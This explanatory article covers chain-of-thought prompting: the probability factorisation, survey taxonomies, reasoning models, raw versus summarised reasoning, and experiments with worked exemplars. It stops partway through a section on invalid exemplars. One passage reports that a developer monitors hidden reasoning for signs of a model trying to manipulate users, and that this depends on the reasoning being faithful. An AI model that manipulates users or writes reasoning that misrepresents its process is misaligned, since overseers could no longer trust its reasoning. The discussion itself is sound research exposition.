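# Chain-of-thought prompting: how surveys classify the methods, and whether the written reasoning is faithful

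## What is chain-of-thought prompting?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of getting a language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on arithmetic, common-sense questions and small symbolic puzzles.

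A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. It may contain only a question, or also instructions and a few worked examples, called exemplars. Prompting is called few-shot if it includes exemplars and zero-shot if it doesn't.

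Take a question of the primary-school kind: Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left? A model that answers directly writes one number:

> 29

A model that writes a chain of thought might produce this instead:

> Each box holds 12 pencils, so 3 boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36. Maya gives away 7, so 36 − 7 = 29. The answer is 29.

Both answers are right, and any current model would solve this problem either way. To answer directly, the network has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction in a single run before it writes "29". In the longer answer, it first works out the multiplication and writes "36". Every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so "36" is already part of the input when it does the subtraction.

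*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) explained why writing out the steps should help. Each run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one before producing a token. Each token takes another run, so writing out steps gives the model more computation before it answers. The written steps also work as a memory, since the model can look back at "36" instead of carrying the value internally. An intermediate result inside the network is a pattern of activity that can be slightly off, and these small errors can build up over a long calculation. Writing the result as "36" makes it exact, which keeps such errors from being carried forward.

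A wrong token is as exact as a correct one, and the model will read it too when generating later steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that solutions quickly became unrecoverable once they went off course, because the models of the time could not correct themselves.

Written steps can affect a model's answer only if they come before it. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations in earlier work usually came after the answer. If a model writes "29, because 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29", it gives the answer first, so the steps that follow can't have changed it.

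### The factorisation

Surveys of the field put all this into the notation of probability. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning*, borrow their symbols from an earlier survey by Qiao and colleagues and write:

p(A, R | T, Q) = p(A | T, Q, R) · p(R | T, Q)

Here p is the probability the model assigns, and the upright bar means "given". T is the prompt (the instruction plus any exemplars), Q is the question, R is the written reasoning and A is the answer. The left-hand side is the probability that the model, given the prompt and the question, writes a particular piece of reasoning and then a particular answer. On the right, p(R | T, Q) is the probability of that reasoning, and p(A | T, Q, R) is the probability of that answer given the reasoning as well.

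In the example of Maya's pencils, Q is the question, R is the two lines of arithmetic and A is 29. Suppose the model writes those two lines 60% of the time, and answers 29 in 95% of the cases where it does. The probability that it writes that reasoning and then answers 29 is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Other reasoning, such as 12 + 12 + 12 − 7, can also lead to 29, so the total probability that the model answers 29 is the sum of such products over every R it might write.

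Each factor breaks down further, token by token. For the reasoning:

p(R | T, Q) = p(r₁ | T, Q) · p(r₂ | T, Q, r₁) · p(r₃ | T, Q, r₁, r₂) · …

where r₁ is the first token of the reasoning, r₂ the second, and so on. The answer term expands in the same way, with the whole of R added to what comes after the bar. This is the generation loop again, in symbols. A direct answer has no R at all, only p(A | T, Q).

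The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two pieces of text a model writes one after the other, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning affects the answer. The answer term still includes Q because the full question about the boxes and pencils is in the model's input, next to the reasoning, when the model writes its final number. The model can therefore compute the answer from Q and ignore R. In that case p(A | T, Q, R) would be the same for any R, and the equation would still hold. If the model had to rely on the reasoning for its information about the question, the term would be p(A | T, R), but models don't normally run with the question removed.

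Suppose the model mistakenly writes 3 × 12 = 38. If it relies on its written steps, it will answer 31, but if it works from the question, it may still answer 29, even though the written arithmetic doesn't lead there. Both outcomes fit the equation, so only experiments can show which process the model uses.

Yu, He and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, writing that most methods generate the reasoning together with the answer, which doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the reasoning. An earlier paper, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), made a stronger claim. It introduced a system that wrote out a worked solution to an algebra problem before picking one of five options, and described the solution as a "more faithful" record of the computation because the answer came from it. But that system could also read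 the question and the options at every step, including the last. Putting the reasoning first rules out a justification composed after the answer is written, but the model might still have given the same answer without the reasoning.

### From worked solutions to reasoning models

The idea of having a model show its work is older than prompting and began with training data. The 2017 system learned from roughly 100,000 algebra problems with written solutions. About a third came from material for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and crowd workers wrote the rest. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps, each with a solution in ordinary language. They fine-tuned existing models on these solutions, which means they continued the models' training with the new examples. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6%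 of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, while a model of the same size trained to give only the final answer solved 5.2%.

Nye and colleagues called their version a scratchpad. To teach addition, they trained models on examples that showed each column and carry of a sum such as 29 + 57. The training examples used numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models trained without a scratchpad failed completely, while those trained with one improved steadily with model size. But when models had to predict the output of real Python programs after training on only 374 programming tasks, they got 10% right by predicting directly and 5% with a scratchpad. With more training data, the scratchpad did better than direct prediction.

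They also tried scratchpads with no extra training. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. This was few-shot prompting with intermediate steps, a year before the name "chain of thought" caught on. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists scratchpads as a forerunner that worked both with and without extra training. A more recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes the scratchpad, as a workspace where later steps reuse stored results, from the chain of thought, as only a sequence. The difference seems small in practice. The "36" in the pencil example is also a stored result that a later step reuses, and both methods work by keeping earlier tokens in the input.

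Wei and colleagues' 2022 contribution was mostly generality. They put worked examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights, so one model could serve for many tasks and nobody had to assemble thousands of written solutions. With eight examples, a large model beat the best earlier results on GSM8K. In the notation of *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), each example changed from a pair (input, output) to a triple (input, chain of thought, output). A zero-shot version, also from 2022, replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step".

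Reasoning steps then became part of training again. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company improved the chain of thought itself through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards the ones that score well. The model learned to notice mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working. Three years earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had found this self-correction missing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, though current models are much more capable than both.

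Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of reasoning models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. That fairly describes their lineage, but reasoning models are trained to write out the steps, so the prompt need not mention them. With prompted reasoning, the wording or the exemplars bring out the steps, and without them the model may go straight to the answer. A reasoning model's steps also tend to be much longer, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens in total according to OpenAI, compared with a few dozen in the pencil example. Developers now mainly adjust a setting for how much effort the model should spend, and on several leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, they cannot switch the reasoning off.

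Results about prompted reasoning in a 2022 model do not necessarily apply to a model whose reasoning was trained directly, and vice versa.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

With reasoning models, it is also less clear whether a reader is seeing the raw reasoning, which is the text the model wrote (R in the equation). The text shown to users under a label such as "thinking" is often a summary of that reasoning.

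OpenAI hid the raw text of o1's reasoning from the start and showed users a model-generated summary. The company wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for instance, an attempt to manipulate the user, and argued that this would work only if the reasoning was not trained to be presentable. It did not want to show users this unpolished reasoning, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The monitoring argument depends on the reasoning being "faithful and legible", and faithfulness is a large assumption.

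For a while other developers did the opposite. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking as models that displayed their reasoning in full. Anthropic's next generation, Claude 4, returns a summary instead, according to the company's *extended thinking* guide. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, states that a different model writes the summary, that many models return no reasoning text unless the developer requests it, and that no setting returns the raw version. Google also returns only summaries of Gemini's thoughts through its programming interface. OpenAI offers an optional summary but withholds the raw tokens, according to its *Reasoning models* guide. Some models that anyone can download and run are exceptions. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks developers who host the company's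 gpt-oss models to return the raw reasoning by default.

Even the complete raw text may not describe the computation that led to 29, and a summary may leave out more. If the screen reads "Multiplied the boxes by the pencils, then subtracted", the summarising model may have omitted a false start or a remark that mattered. Anthropic's assurance that its summaries preserve the key ideas covers only how well they match the raw text. To find out whether written reasoning reflects the process behind an answer, a researcher generally needs the raw text, which requires either a model that exposes it or access from inside the company.

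Work on chain of thought since 2022 has raised two questions. The first is how to group the methods. Researchers have varied nearly every part of the equation, including what goes into T, how many versions of R the model writes, and what happens to those versions before the final answer. Surveys disagree on which of these differences should define a family of methods.

The other question is whether the written reasoning produces the answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as a window that suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but added that the computations behind an answer remained an open question. The following year, Chu and colleagues wrote that one advantage of the method is that it makes the reasoning process "transparent and trustworthy". A reader can trust the steps in that way only if the model used 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29 to reach 29.

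## How do surveys classify the methods?

Surveys have sorted chain-of-thought methods by how people build the prompt, by the shape of the reasoning, by the purpose of each added step and, since 2025, by what a model learns to do in training. A single method has all of these properties, so its category depends on the survey.

Names are a poor guide to the methods because different methods can have the same name. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) compares about forty methods, including two called Tree of Thoughts and three called Graph of Thoughts, with slight differences in hyphenation or plurals. *Beyond Chain-of-Thought* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds superscript letters to tell apart methods with identical names, such as Chain-of-Knowledge. Chu and colleagues use the abbreviation XoT for chain-of-thought reasoning in general,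 while Besta and colleagues use it for one particular method, Everything of Thoughts.

### Building the prompt

Yu and colleagues follow the order in which someone would set up a chain-of-thought prompt. There is a task, a prompt for that task, perhaps some extension of the prompt, and a model to run it on. These are their four factors:

- **Task:** closed-domain questions, which contain everything needed to answer them (the pencil question is one); open-domain questions, for which the model must supply knowledge of its own; and code generation.
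- **Prompt design:** exemplars and textual instructions such as "Let's think step by step". A prompt must have at least one of the two.
- **Extension strategy:** ensembles, which combine several answers; division into sub-problems; external assistance from a knowledge source, a tool or a code interpreter; and rationalisation, which means correcting faulty reasoning.
- **Model:** its size and the text it learned from.

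Only prompt design and extension strategy contain methods, while task and model are conditions under which a method works or fails. Mixing the two makes sense for a survey meant to guide people choosing a strategy. Yu and colleagues contrast their survey with others that mainly collect methods. Someone deciding whether to write exemplars also needs to know the model's size, since in 2023 chain-of-thought prompting typically didn't help models below about ten billion parameters.

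The survey's categories overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to assign each method to a single category. For example, program-aided reasoning, in which the model writes a short program and an interpreter runs it, appears under both code-generation tasks and external assistance. Researchers disagree about what counts as an intermediate step, so the survey includes sub-problems and calls to outside tools. It covers only prompting, so it leaves out uses of chain of thought in reinforcement learning. That omission was minor in 2023, but it now excludes the training behind reasoning models.

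Chu and colleagues classify the methods along three axes, the first of which is how much human effort goes into the prompt. In manual construction, people write the reasoning in the exemplars, while in automatic construction they write none of it. In semi-automatic construction, people write a few pieces of reasoning, and software then generates more or selects the best. According to the survey, manual prompts perform better but take more labour and transfer badly to new subjects. Automatic prompts take little labour but are unstable, and semi-automatic ones fall in between.

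Classifying methods by the human labour they require groups some very different prompts together. "Let's think step by step" counts as automatic, and so does a method that clusters questions, has the model write reasoning for a varied selection of them, and adds the results to the prompt as exemplars. Neither requires anyone to write out a solution, but only the second includes exemplars. Yu and colleagues separate them, treating the first as an instruction and the second as a way to choose exemplars.

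### The shape of the reasoning

The second axis in Chu and colleagues is the shape of the reasoning, which can be a chain, tree or graph. Besta and colleagues built their whole survey around shape and defined it in terms of "thoughts", each of which is one step towards solving the task. Each thought is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends on the first. In the pencil example, "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 7 = 29" are two nodes, with an arrow from the first to the second because the subtraction uses the 36.

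In a chain, each node leads to at most one other. In a tree, a node can lead to several others, so a method can try alternatives and go back. In a graph, several nodes can also lead to the same one. For example, a model can sort two halves of a long list of numbers separately and then merge them. A direct answer with no reasoning is a graph with one node. Every chain is a tree and every tree is a graph, but Besta and colleagues treat the three separately because they perform differently on different tasks.

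Shape alone doesn't separate ordinary chain-of-thought prompting from least-to-most prompting, which lists sub-questions and solves them in order, passing each answer on to the next. Both are chains. The survey therefore records six more properties, including whether the structure fits into one prompt and reply or runs over several. Ordinary chain of thought needs one exchange and least-to-most needs several. The other properties are:

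- how the text represents the structure
- who decides on the structure
- in what order the method works through it
- how that order is represented
- what the method uses beyond prompting, such as fine-tuning, document retrieval or tools

Chu and colleagues and Besta and colleagues both use the labels manual, automatic and semi-automatic, but for different things. Chu and colleagues use them to describe how much human work goes into writing the prompt. Besta and colleagues use them to describe whether the user sets the structure of the reasoning in advance, the model determines it along the way, or the two share control. Chu and colleagues therefore classify Wei and colleagues' original method as manual and "Let's think step by step" as automatic, while Besta and colleagues classify both as semi-automatic.

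Deciding where one thought ends is harder. According to Besta and colleagues, a thought may be a sentence, a plan, a passage, a set of documents or a sequence of numbers. "Each box holds 12 pencils, so 3 boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36" could be one thought or two. The ambiguity matters little when software calls the model separately for each branch, because anyone can count the calls. But when the reasoning is in a single piece of text, its shape depends on how a reader divides it.

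Chu and colleagues add that tree and graph methods are hard to apply to general tasks because someone must define what a partial solution looks like and how one leads to the next. Their chain category also includes reasoning written as computer code or formal logic, which changes the notation but keeps the chain shape.

### The purpose of the added step

The third axis in Chu and colleagues covers five kinds of enhancement: verifying and refining the reasoning, decomposing the question, adding knowledge, combining several samples (self-ensemble), and making reasoning more efficient. The first four aim to improve answers, and the last aims mostly to save time and computation. Efficient reasoning includes speculative decoding, which uses a smaller model to speed up a large one and works on any text, not just reasoning.

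*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) covers prompting as a whole, including chain of thought. It sorts 58 text-based techniques into six categories: few-shot prompting, zero-shot prompting, thought generation, decomposition, ensembling and self-criticism. The first two share a section on in-context learning. Techniques that fit several categories are placed in the most relevant one, which makes the list easy to use but hides the overlap.

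Schulhoff and colleagues' searches produced 4,247 unique records, of which 1,565 were relevant. Two people independently labelled 300 articles and agreed on 92% of them, and a version of GPT-4 helped to screen the rest. In a test on 100 articles with human labels, the model found 75% of the relevant ones, so the screening may have missed a fair number. The survey leaves out techniques designed for one task, prompts made of numerical values instead of words, and anything that involves fine-tuning. It covers methods that call external tools in a separate chapter, as "agents".

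Xia and colleagues went the other way and widened the idea of a chain. Their "Chain-of-X" covers any sequence of components between an input and an output, and they sort the methods by what X is:

- **Intermediates** are steps that break down a problem or gather knowledge about it.
- **Augmentation** adds material from outside, such as instructions, past records, retrieved documents or tools.
- **Feedback** comes from the model itself or from another source.
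- **Models** form a chain when several of them work on the problem in turn.

The survey then sorts the same methods by application into six areas: multi-step reasoning, multi-modal interaction, factuality and safety, following instructions, agents, and evaluation. Some of these chains contain no written reasoning. Chain-of-LoRA, for example, uses a series of small add-on networks, each fine-tuned for its own kind of task. The survey is more useful for seeing how widely the word "chain" is used than for understanding chain-of-thought prompting.

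*Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat et al., 2024) sorts methods by three stages of a reasoning procedure: generating steps, evaluating them and controlling what happens next. The stages are easy to tell apart, but a method can involve more than one. Tree of Thoughts involves all three because it proposes possible next steps, scores them and uses a search algorithm to choose which to pursue.

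Surveys can interpret the same classification scheme differently. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) describes grouping its 29 techniques by "targeted functionalities", meaning what each is supposed to achieve. *The Prompt Canvas* (2024), a review for practitioners, describes the same scheme as a classification by application area.

### Five methods in three schemes

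The table shows how three of these surveys classify five common methods. The zero-shot cue is "Let's think step by step". Automatic exemplars are the model-written ones described above. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most frequent answer.

| Method | Yu and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Besta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot cue | Prompt design: instruction | Automatic construction | Chain, in one exchange |
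| Automatic exemplars | Prompt design: exemplars | Automatic construction | Not listed |
| Least-to-most | Extension: sub-problem division | Enhancement: question decomposition | Chain, over several exchanges |
| Self-consistency | Extension: ensemble | Enhancement: self-ensemble | Tree of depth one |
| Program-aided reasoning | Extension: external assistance | Manual construction; also chain structure | Chain, in one exchange, with tools |

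The first two columns agree fairly well on least-to-most and self-consistency, although the names differ. The third column differs because it classifies the methods on another basis. There, self-consistency is a tree because all the sampled chains start from the same question and never meet or branch again. Chu and colleagues draw the same arrangement as a set of chains with a vote at the end. The two classifications agree on how the method works but differ on whether the question counts as a branching point.

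Program-aided reasoning is harder to classify. Yu and colleagues classify it by its use of an interpreter, which does arithmetic that the model might get wrong. Chu and colleagues classify it first as manual, because people write the exemplars, and then as a chain, because of the form of the reasoning. Under the second scheme, the method becomes automatic if a developer drops the exemplars and simply asks for a program, even though the interpreter does the same job.

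The surveys have one real disagreement, which is over decomposition. Xia and colleagues give ordinary chain-of-thought prompting as the classic example of breaking a problem down. Chu and colleagues write that ordinary chain of thought doesn't explicitly decompose the question, and they reserve the category for methods that first produce sub-questions. In the pencil example, the model works out the total before subtracting, but it never writes "How many pencils are in the boxes?" as a question to answer separately. This counts as decomposition if splitting the work is enough, but not if the model must also state the parts.

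Much of the overlap arises because the methods combine easily. A developer could have a model write its own exemplars, split Maya's question into two sub-questions and write five programs for each, then choose the results by majority vote. This procedure would fit every row of the table except the first. It would also fit the first if the model wrote its exemplars in response to "Let's think step by step".

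An axis can handle such combinations if every method has a value on it. The shape axis nearly meets this condition, but the five enhancements don't, because a method may use several or none. Chu and colleagues list Skeleton-of-Thought both as a tree and as a form of efficient reasoning. The method drafts an outline and then fills in its points in parallel, so both labels are correct: "tree" describes its structure and "efficient reasoning" its purpose.

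The test scores in the surveys can't show which categories matter most. Chu and colleagues collected results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. Chain-of-thought prompting scored about 60%, least-to-most 68%, program-aided reasoning 72% and self-consistency 78%. They warn that the numbers come from separate papers with different set-ups and show only a rough trend. Self-consistency also reaches its score by running the model many times.

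### What reasoning models changed

The surveys of 2023 and 2024 mostly describe steps that a person or program carries out, such as writing the exemplars, splitting the question and collecting the answers. Reasoning models do some of this without being prompted to. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies methods by features of the reasoning itself, starting with the distinction between short and long chains of thought.

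Suppose the reasoning consists of steps n₁, n₂, …, nₖ. A short chain of thought satisfies three conditions:

1. The number of steps is small: k ≤ Bₛ, where Bₛ is an upper limit.
2. Each step leads only to the next one: nᵢ → nᵢ₊₁.
3. No step occurs twice: nᵢ ≠ nⱼ whenever i ≠ j.

A long chain of thought relaxes all three restrictions. The limit on the number of steps rises to a much larger Bₗ, which the survey calls deep reasoning. One step may lead to several alternatives (extensive exploration), and the reasoning may return to an earlier step to check or correct it (feasible reflection).

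A long version of the pencil solution might start with the error 3 × 12 = 38 and reach 31, then check the multiplication by adding 12 + 12 + 12 and correct the answer to 29. The correction is reflection, and the alternative calculation is exploration. The pencil problem is too simple to need this, but the same behaviour helps on problems where the first approach often fails.

The most elaborate prompting methods don't meet this standard. Chen and colleagues exclude Tree of Thoughts because it includes exploration but not reflection, and the original Graph of Thoughts because its deep reasoning was too weak. Earlier surveys classed these methods as the most advanced shapes, but Chen and colleagues treat them as forerunners, each with part of what reasoning models later combined.

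The formal conditions are less exact than they look. The definition requires one of Bₛ and Bₗ to be much larger than the other, but doesn't give a size for either. The survey also describes Wei and colleagues' 2022 work as a demonstration of long chain of thought, although its few linear steps are the standard example of the short kind. The earlier difficulty with thoughts is worse here, because all the branching and backtracking happens inside one text, and someone has to read it and decide where an alternative begins.

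Long chains of thought also blur the line that Besta and colleagues drew between one exchange and several. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes how a long chain does the search that once required outside structures such as Tree of Thoughts. A model can also correct itself in a single run, whereas Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, needed repeated calls. Outside methods are still useful, since a developer can sample several long chains and compare their answers. Chen and colleagues call this parallel scaling, as opposed to vertical scaling, which makes a single chain longer.

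After researchers began training models to reason, surveys of that training appeared. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) covers fine-tuning on chains of thought. It sorts the work first by modes of human thinking, taken from the Six Thinking Hats framework, and then by the technique that produces each mode. Schulhoff and colleagues had excluded fine-tuning from their survey a year earlier, so two surveys of chain of thought can have almost no methods in common.

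*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, June 2026) has the broadest recent scheme. It sorts more than 300 papers into nine paradigms: chain of thought, multi-hop reasoning (which links several facts), mathematical, commonsense, visual and temporal, code and algorithmic, retrieval-augmented, tool-augmented or agentic, and reinforcement learning. It also arranges 36 families of methods in a grid. The columns show how the reasoning is composed, and the rows run from training foundations up to high-level cognition.

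Some of these paradigms are defined by subject, others by source of information or way of training, so they overlap. A model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems in a chain of thought belongs to at least three of them. No property determines a method's place in this grid the way atomic number determines an element's place in the chemical periodic table.

The survey's counts of papers by year include no chain-of-thought papers before 2024, although Wei and colleagues named the technique in 2022, so the counts reflect which papers the survey selected rather than the growth of the field. Anand and colleagues also caution that progress is hard to compare across paradigms, because a gain may come from the prompt, the retrieved documents, the checking method or the structure of a benchmark.

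Surveys still classify methods by prompt, because many readers can change only the prompt. *How to Ask the AI* (August 2026), a survey for users, lists five strategies: direct, reasoning-based, retrieval or tool-augmented, ensemble-based and self-improving. It puts chain of thought, Tree of Thoughts and least-to-most under reasoning-based. This grouping would be too coarse for a researcher comparing search methods, but a user mainly wants to know whether to ask for steps at all.

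### A grouping by what changes

The next four sections group prompting methods by what they change. The first group changes the exemplars and the second changes the instruction, so both alter the prompt T in the equation p(A, R | T, Q). The third splits the question Q into smaller questions. The fourth has the model write more than one chain of reasoning R, or revise the one it has, and then votes on the results, checks them or searches through them.

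This classification is closest to the prompt-design and extension categories in Yu and colleagues, but it doesn't treat task and model as separate categories. Its advantage is that a researcher can change one of these things, hold the others fixed and see what happens to the answer. Sorting by labour would put the zero-shot cue and automatic exemplars together, so an effect of the exemplars could look like an effect of the instruction. Sorting by shape would put ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and least-to-most together, although only least-to-most gives the model separate questions.

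Some methods don't clearly fit one category. Automatically generated exemplars belong in the same category as handwritten ones. Program-aided reasoning belongs under splitting, because it divides the work between the model, which writes the program, and the interpreter, which runs it.

A developer can also apply any of the four changes to a model that already reasons at length, so training is not a fifth group.

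## What do worked examples in the prompt teach the model?

With two exemplars, a few-shot prompt for the question about Maya's pencils might look like this:

> A farmer fills 4 crates with 6 melons each and sells 5 melons. How many melons are left? Each crate holds 6 melons, so 4 crates hold 4 × 6 = 24. The farmer sells 5, so 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19.
>
> Tom has 15 stamps and buys 2 packs of 10. How many stamps does he have now? Each pack holds 10 stamps, so 2 packs hold 2 × 10 = 20. Tom already had 15, so 15 + 20 = 35. The answer is 35.
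>
> Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left?

Each earlier question in the prompt is followed by some working and then "The answer is", so the model will probably answer in the same format. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the examples would skip the working and give only "The answer is 19" and "The answer is 35", and the model would tend to write only a number.

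Worked examples show the model both a layout and a correct method for that kind of problem. To find out which of these helps, researchers have altered the examples and measured the effect on accuracy.

### The 2022 experiments

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four sets of arithmetic word problems. They tested five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, UL2 and Codex. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% when the exemplars gave only answers and 56.9% when they included reasoning. Including reasoning raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 9.6% to 29.9% but lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter one from 4.9% to 4.1%. The small models of the time wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and the largest PaLM scored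 94.1% with or without reasoning on those that needed a single operation.

Three control experiments tested simpler explanations for the gain. On GSM8K, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters scored 6.5% with answer-only exemplars and 14.3% with chains of thought. The controls changed what came with the answer:

- **Equation only (5.4%).** The model wrote an equation and then the answer. One question describes a player who scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, mixing up minutes and points. With a chain of thought, it first worked out 5 points for the second half and then the correct total of 9. On an easier set of problems, ASDiv, the equation alone did almost as well as the full reasoning.
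- **Extra tokens only (6.4%).** The model wrote a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The dots gave it more runs of the network before the answer, but no intermediate results to read back.
- **Reasoning after the answer (6.1%).** The exemplars contained the same reasoning, moved to the end.

The dots are weak evidence against the idea that extra computation helps, because an equation is shorter than a full solution and LaMDA had no training in using dots. The third control is more informative. If the exemplars helped only by activating relevant knowledge, their reasoning should have helped whether it came before or after the answer. The gain disappeared when the model wrote its steps after the answer, so writing them first did raise accuracy on average.

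### Choosing the exemplars

The choice of worked examples can matter a great deal. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA scored 99.6% when one researcher wrote the reasoning in the examples and 71.4% when another did. Two researchers could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third researcher's examples the model did it perfectly.

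One way to choose worked examples is to pick problems with long solutions. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) used the eight GSM8K training problems with the most steps. These averaged nine steps each, compared with about three in the handwritten examples. A version of GPT-3 then solved 55.4% of the test problems, up from 48.1%. Longer solutions also make the prompt longer, so they compared eight nine-step examples with 24 three-step examples, for a total of 72 steps in each prompt. Accuracy was 58.5% with the nine-step examples and 51% with the three-step ones, a difference of 15 questions out of only 200. Small models did not benefit meaningfully from complex examples.

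Fu and colleagues also reported that changing the label "Q:" to "Question:" added 4 points on those 200 questions, almost as much as the 5.5 points from switching to complex examples.

Another rule is to choose questions that the model finds uncertain. In *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model answers each of up to 1,000 training questions ten times. The simplest measure of uncertainty is disagreement:

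u = h / k

where k is the number of attempts and h is the number of different answers. If ten attempts at the pencil question give 29 seven times, 31 twice and 36 once, then u = 3/10. A 4–3–3 split also gives 3/10, although the model is clearly less sure. Entropy, the other main measure, separates the two cases:

u = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

where P(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. The 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.80 and the 4–3–3 split 1.09. Asking the model how confident it was did not work, because it was usually overconfident.

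A person then writes solutions to the most uncertain questions to use as exemplars. To separate the effect of choosing the questions from the effect of writing new solutions, Diao and colleagues had the same annotator solve randomly chosen questions as well. Using the uncertain questions instead of the random ones raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78.6% to 82.2% with Codex, and from 63.9% to 73.2% with the weaker GPT-3 version. Accuracy also varied with who wrote the solutions. With Codex, a second annotator's solutions to the selected questions gave 84.0%.

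Both methods need someone to write the solutions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, had the model write them, using the instruction "Let's think step by step". At first they gave each test question the exemplars most similar to it, but these worked less well than random ones. The model tended to make the same mistake on similar questions, so a wrong exemplar encouraged it to repeat the mistake. For instance, several questions asked how long a chef would need to cook the remaining potatoes, and the model calculated the time for all the potatoes. Of 128 questions the model had failed without exemplars, it still failed 46.9% with similar exemplars and 25.8% with random ones.

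Their method, Auto-CoT, therefore spreads the exemplars over different kinds of question:

1. A separate network turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar questions close together.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into k groups, usually eight.
3. Software sorts each group by distance from its centre, so that the most typical question comes first.
4. Starting with that question, the model writes a solution. The software keeps the first one whose question has at most 60 tokens and whose reasoning has at most five steps. On most arithmetic sets, the answer must also appear in the reasoning.
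5. The k solved questions go in front of every test question.

Auto-CoT roughly matched or beat handwritten exemplars on all ten datasets, scoring 47.9% against 46.9% on GSM8K, even though some of its own exemplars were wrong. In one GSM8K exemplar, a shop has 100 customers on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 in total over the three days, but the written solution gives 500 for the third day instead of 250. On a simpler arithmetic dataset, accuracy did not drop significantly even when half the exemplars were wrong.

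Similar exemplars help when they are correct. With human-written solutions, Zhang and colleagues got better results from similar questions than from random ones. Diversity mainly protects against repeated errors. But the clustering used to get diverse exemplars mostly picks GSM8K problems with three or four steps and misses the harder ones, according to *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023). *CDW-CoT* (2025) keeps the clusters but tailors the prompt to each question instead of using one fixed set of exemplars.

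The number of exemplars matters less than their content. Yu and colleagues report that most of the gain comes from the first two. They found no ordering that works for every model and task. In most of the 2022 experiments, shuffling the exemplars barely changed accuracy. The coin task was an exception, perhaps because it has only two possible answers. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) describes a suspected cause of order effects in GPT-3, its tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt.

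### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

If wrong exemplars do so little harm, the model may not be learning its method from them. Wang, Min and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) by making the reasoning in every exemplar invalid. They divided reasoning into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the items a solver must work through to reach the answer, which in arithmetic are the numbers and equations. Language templates are the words around them. In "3 boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36", the numbers and the equation are bridging objects, and "boxes hold" belongs to the template.

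One of the exemplars asks how many chocolates remain if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which doesn't appear in the question, to reach the correct answer of 39. Other versions shuffled the parts of the original steps, or replaced the steps with reasoning about someone's hair. The table gives the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K questions.

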